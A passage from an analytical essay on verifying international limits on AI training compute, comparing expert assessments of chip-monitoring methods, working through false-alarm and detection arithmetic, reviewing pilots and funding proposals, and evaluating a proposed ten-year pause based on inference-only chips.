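Cost includes equipment, lost computing speed and the staff who investigate alarms. A working site's accounts would be better evidence than an engineer's estimate, because the cost depends heavily on the method chosen. For example, Baker and colleagues calculate that if existing chips proved too insecure to report on themselves, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

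The best evidence for deployment time would be a delivery schedule from the companies that would make and install the equipment. External sensors can work with existing chips, but precise results might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

Test results also go out of date. A system that reliably catches violations involving 10,000 chips will not be enough once violators need only 1,000. A study should therefore report the smallest violation the system can detect and set a date for repeating the tests. A new generation of chips or a new training method should also prompt a retest.

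### Three assessments compared

No study yet meets all these requirements. The main assessments instead collect methods from the literature and judge how well each would work.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and arranged more than 20 methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters, combined with repeating some of the declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer would carry out all four verification tasks on its own, so each extra layer would be a backup.

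Baker and colleagues suggest a plausible answer to every problem they found, and conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system. But they expect violators to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though their effectiveness is unclear. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person on a forbidden project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With the same chance per person, it would be 18% for a team of 20.

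In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to working in practice:

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | Software-based location checks |
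| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Metering on the chip |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari then considers how well each mechanism suits four settings. Domestic regulators can rely largely on mechanisms that are available now or will be soon, such as cloud companies' billing records and identity checks on customers. An agreement between two states would depend more on location checks, remote attestation and export controls. Companies regulating themselves can use only mechanisms that each company can adopt alone.

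A multilateral treaty is the hardest case. Ansari identifies six core mechanisms for it: metering on the chip, proof of training, the guarantee processor, built-in off-switches, inspections and supply-chain controls. Only inspections and supply-chain controls are ready or nearly ready.

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report provides a third opinion. The table compares what the three say about similar methods.

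| Method | Baker and colleagues | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying work by power or telemetry | Useful only as a supplement | Deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion | Probably difficult against a state |
| Repeating declared work | Promising, but needs better tests for faked records | Requires R&D | Needs a cluster both sides trust, which is hard to arrange |
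| Guarantee processors or network taps | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Requires R&D | One version could be designed and tested in under two years |
| Physical inspection | Good for tracking declared chips, weaker for finding hidden ones | Deployable now | Could start immediately |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready, but of unclear effectiveness | Not rated | Likely to be effective |

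All three consider most treaty-grade technical methods unfinished but think inspectors could start work soon. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the assessments are not independent. Scher and Thiergart cite Baker's work before its publication, Baker and colleagues thank both for their help, and Ansari relies on many of the same sources.

Some of the disagreements come from different assumptions about the adversary, and others from differences of judgement. For example, Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Ansari about the guarantee processor, but neither side has a working model to test.

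Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of the literature, without a formal expert survey or independent review, and that secret work may be further ahead. Some ratings are debatable. For example, Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but also cites an auditing framework whose strictest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive hardware tests. That framework's designers call this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

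Ratings can also become outdated quickly. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Later that year, experiments such as Gargiulo and Kulp's began to provide them, though theirs covered only one chip.

### What the error rates mean in practice

A daily check with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 1,000 false alarms each time it ran on 100,000 chips doing only permitted work. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common violations are. Suppose the check catches half of all misuse. If the operator is misusing 10,000 of the chips, the verifier will get about 5,000 correct alarms a day and 900 false ones. If the operator is misusing only 100, there will be about 50 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 will be correct.

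The verifier could investigate only chips that fail three days in a row. If false alarms occur at random, this rule would reduce them to about one every ten days, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a misused chip over those three days to 12.5%. The rule would not help with a permitted job that triggers the check every day.

Random sampling is another way to reduce the work, and the formula for finding altered chips applies here too. If the operator misuses a tenth of its chips and each check catches half of the misuse it meets, the chance that 60 independent checks find at least one violation is

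1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so 60 would do for 10,000 chips or a million.

But with a 1% false-alarm rate, 60 checks on an honest operator would have a 45% chance of raising at least one alarm, so a single alarm cannot justify an accusation. If the verifier instead made 150 checks and made an accusation only after five or more alarms, it would still catch the violator nearly 95% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest operator less than 2% of the time.

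These figures apply only if each check succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the operator has a disguise with a 50% chance of working, and that if it works on one chip, it works on all of them. Sixty checks would then catch the violation only about half the time, and further checks would not help. The verifier must also choose the chips itself and give no warning, or the operator could move the forbidden work to chips that won't be checked.

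### When layers share a weakness

Using several methods can reduce the number of missed violations dramatically. If three layers each miss 20% of violations and their failures are independent, the share that escapes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If a single weakness causes all of the failures, the same violations escape every layer and the share is still 20%.

The truth probably lies in between. Suppose violators can defeat every layer at once in 5% of cases, and that each layer still misses 20% overall. Outside those 5% of cases, each layer then misses about 15.8%, and the total share that escapes is

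0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%

This is almost seven times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce it only to 5.1%, so finding the shared weakness would help much more than adding another sensor.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but they also describe several weaknesses that layers could share. All the technical layers need secure hardware and software, and some of it may come from suppliers that the verifier does not trust. If the verifier repeats declared work on the same model of chip that the operator uses, one hidden back door could corrupt both the work and the check. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail if a government used a small, loyal team and watched it closely.

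Combining technical checks with checks on people should make the checks more independent of each other. A state that wanted to alter chips secretly would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. The two kinds of check could still fail together if the state controlled both the equipment and the staff.

Adding layers also increases false alarms if the verifier investigates every flag. Three independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag about 3% of honest chips, or 2,970 a day out of 100,000. Requiring two of the three checks to agree would reduce this to about 30 a day, but the share of missed violations would rise from 0.8% to 10.4%, even if the layers were fully independent.

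### A staged trial

A trial could begin with one chip and become more realistic at each stage:

| Stage | What it can test | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Whether forbidden work leaves a usable trace, and which disguises hide it | Outsiders cannot beat a fixed detector, including on chips it has not seen before |
| One server | Traffic between chips, forged readings and physical tampering | Opening the server or replaying old readings leaves evidence |
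| Working cluster | False alarms from real users, repairs and software updates, as well as cost and lost speed | Staff can investigate every alarm, and the operator accepts the cost |
| Site run by an adversarial team | Whether the complete system catches planned deception in time | The verifier catches violations early and rarely accuses an honest operator |

Gargiulo and Kulp's study belongs to the one-chip stage. It also shows why designers should fix a detector's settings before a trial, because Gargiulo and Kulp added their most successful rule after seeing which disguise had worked.

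At the adversarial site, one team would control the building, the computers and the staff, and another would act as the verifier. A referee would secretly decide when violations happened and include long periods with none, so that the verifier could not score well just by raising alarms. The first team should be able to open equipment, falsify records and exploit repairs, because a real state could.

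Such exercises would be slow and expensive, so there would probably be few of them. If a verifier caught 20 out of 20 mock violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Researchers would therefore have to combine the site results with those of many smaller tests, and check that the same disguises worked equally well in both kinds of test.

IFP notes that a live test would probably not reveal whether someone could blackmail an employee or plant a back door in the hardware, so it recommends that experts also look for such weaknesses on paper. IFP also thinks it is virtually impossible for a mock competition to match the attacks a leading state could carry out.

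### Pilots under way

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two projects that go beyond a single chip. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that also hosted the H200 in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. It is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method for repeating inference. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory.

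The other project, by the startup Lucid Computing, is closer to an adversarial trial. Lucid has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because Lucid cannot choose only the easy tests. However, the article comes from the developers and gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for either project.

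A separate pilot tested whether an outsider can evaluate a model confidentially. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used protected computing features to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot was useful practice in protecting a cooperative company's secrets, but it did not test whether a hostile operator could cheat.

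### IFP's plan for larger tests

Much larger trials would need more people and equipment than the field has. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for guarantee-processor research and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware-enabled mechanisms more generally. IFP also reports that a single modern rack can cost over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

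IFP therefore recommends a public-private consortium to fund and coordinate the work. AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US agency for testing AI, would lead it together. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, more than five times its present budget.

The consortium would provide shared test hardware that researchers could tamper with and even break. It would also offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as classifying work despite tampering or reducing the computation needed for cryptographic proofs. IFP cites the ZPrize competitions, which paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speeds improved between 2.3-fold and 11.3-fold, and one category improved by up to 150-fold. Similar gains would make AI proofs much more practical, though earlier progress in other kinds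 of cryptography does not guarantee them.

IFP's most ambitious proposal is a "grand challenge" that resembles the last stage of the trial. Each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt, or up to roughly 1,000 H100s, and run real AI work on it. The teams would make mock agreements, such as one that permits inference but not pre-training, and install monitoring equipment on one another's clusters if both sides agreed. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught or proved that another team had broken one.

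This would give both attackers and defenders a reason to improve, which ordinary laboratory studies often don't do. But the clusters would have about a hundredth as many chips as the 100,000-chip example. They could not show how many false alarms a frontier data centre would produce, or how hard it would be to search a country for hidden chips.

IFP also recommends building a complete verifiable data centre, probably through a series of pilots, and having intelligence agencies try to defeat it. The US defence research agency DARPA would fund complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying research. One model for this effort is Project Vela, the US programme for detecting nuclear tests.

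American leadership could make other governments less willing to trust the equipment. IFP acknowledges this but considers speed more important than international support at first. That is reasonable for early prototypes, but for a treaty with China, postponing joint design could lead to late changes that use up the time saved. IFP does suggest that the US-China dialogue start discussing which technologies the two countries would use.

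### How long development could take

Baker and colleagues would begin with development and pilots, then have the best available attackers test the system, and manufacture equipment only after that. This order would avoid installing millions of devices with a flaw that a good test could have found, but a failed test would delay every later step.

Ansari estimates that the most important built-in mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy, based on CNAS's estimates. If manufacturers started in early 2027, the mechanisms would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035 by CNAS's figures. Ansari thinks governments could lose the power to require them between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and distributed training improves. If that happens in 2032, even the fastest schedule would be slightly too late.

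Both sets of dates are rough, and equipment added to existing chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate for one such design covers development and testing, but not installation across the world's data centres. If governments wanted an agreement before the technology was ready, IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

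## A university study of a ten-year training pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". They propose that governments stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years by changing which chips factories make. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus and in an op-ed with the economist Barry Eichengreen (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*), which Mint published in English.

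The plan has four steps:

1. Factories stop making training-capable chips, such as Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs.
2. Governments register the existing ones and check that nobody is training new frontier models on them.
3. Factories make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones.
4. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.

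Holliday calls this a template that governments could adapt. The authors leave policymakers to decide whether a pause is desirable. They assume that the United States and China both want one, but only if each can confirm that the other is pausing. They also assume that the chip supply chain stays concentrated.

### Stopping production

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, supports the second assumption. It measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market, scores 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. Frontier model development scores only about 500, so enforcing a rule on chip production means watching far fewer companies than enforcing one on developers.

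Eichengreen and colleagues would also control rare earths and lithography machines. One of ASML's most advanced machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. *AI breakout time*, a similar pause proposal on the LessWrong forum, points out that a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one.

According to Fithian, China has probably come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own, but it still needs foreign parts. If either superpower refused to pause, he thinks others could slow it down a lot but would find it much harder to stop it.

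Gan found that when compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project catches up faster the later it starts. The Berkeley plan would also remove this problem by halting production, so that the stock of training-capable chips stops growing when the pause begins.

But factories that switch to inference-only chips would keep most of the equipment and skills needed to make the old ones. A government that left the agreement could probably restart production much faster than it could build a new industry, so inspectors would have to stay in the factories for the whole ten years.

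### Monitoring the chips that already exist

Inference-only chips will take time to design and manufacture. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the guarantee processor will take roughly four to eight years to come into widespread use, which gives some idea of how long. Until then, the plan would rely on registries, inspections and power readings. Fithian concedes that the verification tools "are still being developed" and will probably need some time to become reliable.

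He expects registration to be easier because expensive equipment leaves records when it is made, sold and written off against tax. An American business that spends $10 million on computers will report it to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. At $30,000 per H100, that sum buys about 330 chips, so tax records could reveal quite small clusters. Such records are less useful against a smuggler, or against a government that controls them.

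Fithian says governments must register the "vast majority" of chips. In practice this would have to mean nearly all of them, because 0.5% of the world's stock would be enough for the 145-day example run. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a census that is comprehensive enough.

For registered chips, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple temporary rule requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Any training would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out how large each run was. The power meter simulated in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* would suit this rule. Kimpson, of the University of Melbourne, and his co-authors plan to test it on real GPUs. Their test would be much narrower than Berkeley's study, but it would directly show whether this step can work.

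If rivals did not trust such monitoring, they could fall back on supervised power cuts. Barnett notes that the cuts would eliminate the income from inference, which the Berkeley group wants to preserve.

### Why inference and training are hard to separate

Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference needs. However, the two sets of operations overlap. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of parameters *W* to give an output *y*:

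*y* = *Wx*

During training, the backward pass arrives at this layer with *δ*, which shows how the loss would change if *y* changed slightly. The chip then calculates two more results:

slope for the input = *W*ᵀ*δ*

slope for the parameters = *δx*ᵀ

The ᵀ means that the rows and columns are swapped. The slope for the input goes back to the previous layer, and the slope for the parameters goes to the optimiser. Both are calculated by matrix multiplication, like the forward pass. An operator who can load any numbers into an inference chip can also load *W*ᵀ as though it were an ordinary model. Removing the backward pass from the chip's software would therefore make training less convenient but would not prevent it.

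Designers can make training harder by limiting other things it needs. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of chip designs, lists among these needs optimiser updates, more memory, greater numerical precision and scalable links between chips. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradient and the optimiser's records, while inference with 4-bit parameters stores half a byte. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore need about 16 terabytes for training and half a terabyte for inference, not counting the intermediate results that training also has to keep.

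| Restriction on the chip | Effect on training | How an operator might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Small parameter updates disappear in rounding | Do the updates on ordinary processors |
| Little memory | The optimiser's records do not fit | Spread the model over more chips |
| Slow links | Chips wait for one another's gradients | Exchange results less often |
| Only signed models will load | Every updated model needs a new signature | Steal the signing key or exploit a firmware flaw |
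| Parameters fixed in the circuits | Nothing can update the main parameters | Train elsewhere, or change only small add-ons |

Limits on precision, memory and links make training slower or more expensive, while signatures and fixed parameters prevent the operator from changing the model. Holliday says the chips could be set up to run only approved models that have passed safety standards. Regulators could then approve an improved version later, but the security of this approach would depend on keys and firmware, which a state might be able to attack.

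### What existing inference chips can do

Chip companies already make hardware for particular parts of inference. AI Central's newsletter article *Tools For The Job* describes how they now divide the work between two kinds of chip. One processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the other generates the answer token by token, which mainly takes fast memory. Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and now sells a system in which its own GPUs process prompts and Groq's processors generate answers. AMD and Cerebras announced a similar partnership in July 2026.

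These products show that specialised inference hardware can attract large investments, but not that such hardware is incapable of training. Nvidia's and AMD's systems use ordinary GPUs to read prompts, and Cerebras's chip can also train models. Prompt reading will probably be harder to restrict than output generation, because it uses the same large matrix multiplications as the forward pass in training.

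*Exstill* (2026) describes a more specialised chip. A model's architecture is built into its circuits, but the owner can replace the parameters. The chip is meant for the small models that assist a frontier model, for example by drafting text or enforcing safety rules. A new model of the same architecture needs only a training run, not a new chip. This flexibility is useful in a fast-moving market but makes the chip less suitable for a pause, unless it also rejects unsigned parameters.

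### Chips with a model built in

Eichengreen and colleagues give a stricter example, a chip with both the architecture and the parameters of an approved model built in. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1, made by the startup Taalas. The chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. A single transistor can store four bits of a parameter and do the multiplication that uses them. The factory permanently sets the parameters in read-only memory. A smaller writable memory holds the text of the current conversation in processed form.

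Ordinary AI chips use about 90% of their energy to move data, including parameters that they repeatedly fetch from memory. The HC1 does not have to fetch them. Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as an H200, and that the card uses about 200 watts. AI Central notes that nobody had published an independent test.

The HC1 is good evidence that a chip can be fast at inference and almost useless for training a new model. An operator with 1,000 HC1s has 1,000 copies of the same small model. The chips cannot store an updated version of it, no matter how fast the links between them are.

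It also does not need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. If larger versions could do without them too, governments could close the factories that supply both or ration their output. Anyone trying to make training-capable chips secretly would then find it much harder to get parts.

Larger versions are the main uncertainty. The HC1 is already 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that factories normally print in one piece. At the same density, a model with one trillion parameters would need about 125 chips, each containing a different part. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) adds that fixed parameters reduce only some of the resources needed for inference. The model must still store and compare information about the text it is processing, which takes more resources as the text gets longer.

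The HC1 also has a loophole because its writable memory accepts adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour. An operator could train an adapter on other hardware, or try small changes to one on the HC1 and keep those that improved the results. Neither method is likely to produce a new frontier model, but either might remove safety training from an existing one. A regulator could require signatures for adapters or ban them, but under a complete ban nobody could correct a dangerous flaw in the built-in model without replacing the chip.

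The biggest commercial drawback of model-specific chips is that they become obsolete when a better model appears. According to *Exstill*, the small models around frontier systems change every few months. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would make these chips more attractive because the best model would stay the same for years. This is one of the strongest parts of their plan, since manufacturers would profit from making the chips the treaty allows.

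### Combining many inference-only chips

"Impractical for training" needs a number. Suppose an operator diverts *M* inference-only chips, each of which trains *s* times more slowly than an H100. Together they can do the work of

*M* ÷ *s* H100s

A million chips, each ten times slower than an H100, would equal 100,000 H100s, enough to finish the example run in 145 days. If each chip were 1,000 times slower, the run would take about 40 years. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold each year, then after three years those slower chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 months. A tenfold slowdown would therefore be far too small to sustain a ten-year pause, and even a thousandfold slowdown might not be enough.

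The value of *s* should also be measured on large groups of chips, because slow links barely affect a chip working alone. Scher and Thiergart's cap on data links would make low-communication training about 100 times slower, and limits on memory and precision might slow it further. A realistic test would give several teams a few thousand inference-only chips, let them rewrite the software, and measure how quickly the best team could train a model. Until someone runs such a test, the false-alarm and detection rates for existing chips are weak evidence about whether the new ones are safe.

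If the chips passed such a test, the plan would protect secrets better than most alternatives. Inspectors could check designs at the factory and take apart random samples without seeing what each data centre does. A government could run classified inference without a rival's power probe attached to its computers, but it would still have to accept inspections for old chips and hidden factories.

### Retiring the old chips

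Waiting for old chips to break would take far too long. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 96% would still work after a decade, though failures would probably rise with age. Owners would therefore have to hand over working chips for destruction or supervised storage. Stored chips would be cheaper to bring back when the pause ended, but a government could seize them to restart training early.

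Eichengreen and colleagues would allow one exception. Training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that users declare and others can observe. Barnett likewise thinks a treaty should permit some small or narrow training runs. The preserves would make a pause less harmful to science, but one with 10,000 H100s could complete the example run in about four years, or much sooner if algorithms improved. The host country could also seize a preserve, so several small ones in different countries would be safer.

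### Would it last ten years?

Eichengreen and colleagues say a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. If a forbidden run takes *N* chips today and *H* chips remain hidden, the pause can last ten years only if the annual efficiency gain stays below

(*N* ÷ *H*)^(1/10)

*N* depends on what the violator wants. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which is similar to the example run. A state that already had access to Astra would gain little by copying it, so a more relevant violation may be a run ten times larger. That would take a million chips for 145 days, or about 400,000 for a year, which fits the authors' figure of hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

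The table shows the highest annual gain that a ten-year pause could tolerate, assuming that the run still takes 145 days:

| Chips needed today | 10,000 hidden | 1,000 hidden | 100 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.26x | 1.58x | 2.0x |
| 1,000,000 | 1.58x | 2.0x | 2.5x |

All of these are below the usual estimate of 3x a year, which *Beyond Training* (2026) also uses. At 3x, 10,000 hidden chips would be enough for the smaller run after two years and the larger run after about four. Even with 100 hidden chips, the larger run would be possible after 8.4 years.

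A pause should slow efficiency gains, because developers would have fewer chips for experiments and less commercial reason to train. But the Berkeley plan restricts chips, and existing AI models could still be used to search for better training methods. Holliday is right that a model running on inference-only chips could not use those chips to train its successor, though it could invent an algorithm that could be run on a hidden cluster.

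Scher suggests using classifiers to search the prompts and outputs of all inference for forbidden research. This would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster, and it would remove much of the privacy that inference-only chips offer.

Developers could also make existing models more capable without new training. Besides longer reasoning, *Beyond Training* lists sampling many answers and connecting models to other software. Cheaper and faster inference makes all of these methods easier. If Taalas's figures are correct, an HC1 could make 74 attempts at a single user's problem in the time an H200 takes to make one. A government worried about dangerous capabilities, not just new models, would need additional rules.

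A ten-year pause therefore looks possible only if governments find nearly all the old chips and efficiency gains fall well below recent estimates. A pause of two to four years is much easier to defend.

### How conspicuous cheating would be

Fithian's main reply to doubts about verification is that a serious violation would be huge. He compares it to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of one painting. The cheater would have to take over a large fleet of chips and convince the world for months or years that the chips were doing something else, such as profitable inference. He also says China has less AI hardware than OpenAI does.

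Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China has around two million H100-equivalents in total. The 100,000-chip run would take 5% of them, and the run ten times larger would take about 20% for a year. Diverting 20% of a country's chips should be hard to hide if most of them are registered and monitored, but diverting 5% might be possible, especially if some military sites are exempt.

Early in the pause, verification tools would be weak, but violations would be large and therefore easier to detect. By the end, most of the old chips should be gone. The most dangerous period may be in between, if algorithms improve substantially before owners hand over their old chips.

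Eichengreen and colleagues also point out that states would be in a repeated game, so a state that cheated could lose more from the collapse of cooperation than it gained. RAND's model suggests that this threat deters cheating less as AGI approaches. A pause that stops progress should keep AGI further away and so make the threat more effective. But if everyone knows when the pause will end, states have little future cooperation left to lose in its last few months.

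### Cost and market power

The op-ed does not estimate the cost of the pause. Replacing 20.2 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion. The real cost could be much lower, because newer chips do more work per dollar and owners would have replaced many old ones anyway. But halting production before inference-only chips were ready would cause a shortage, and owners would lose the remaining value of chips they had to retire early. Society would also have to wait for whatever benefits new models might bring.

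Eichengreen and colleagues warn that companies whose models were already approved might become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their market power. Model-specific chips could make this worse, since a customer could not switch to a rival's model without buying new hardware. Regulators could require developers to license their models to several chip makers, but would also need some control over prices.

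### Objections to a pause

Several recent critics have objected to pauses in general, without addressing the Berkeley group's chip design. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak responded to a call for a pause from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, by saying that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Monitoring factories and large data centres would not require surveillance that extreme, but sustaining the pause for ten years might, if inspectors eventually had to find clusters of 100 chips or governments had to restrict research to slow the efficiency gains.

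Others doubt that governments will agree. Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore called a global pause "structurally unlikely" after Anthropic's appeal in June (Hahn, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*). Holliday also thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but says it could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

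Amodei supports slowing AI development, but in an essay of 30 November 2026 he called pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology offers great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that reducing the danger to a very low level will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, but resume cautiously if China seemed determined to race.

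Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against the Berkeley plan, which applies only if China pauses too and each side can check the other. Holliday thinks the United States could still pause for a while if China refused, and that doing so might encourage China to join, but he does not claim that a US-only pause would last ten years.
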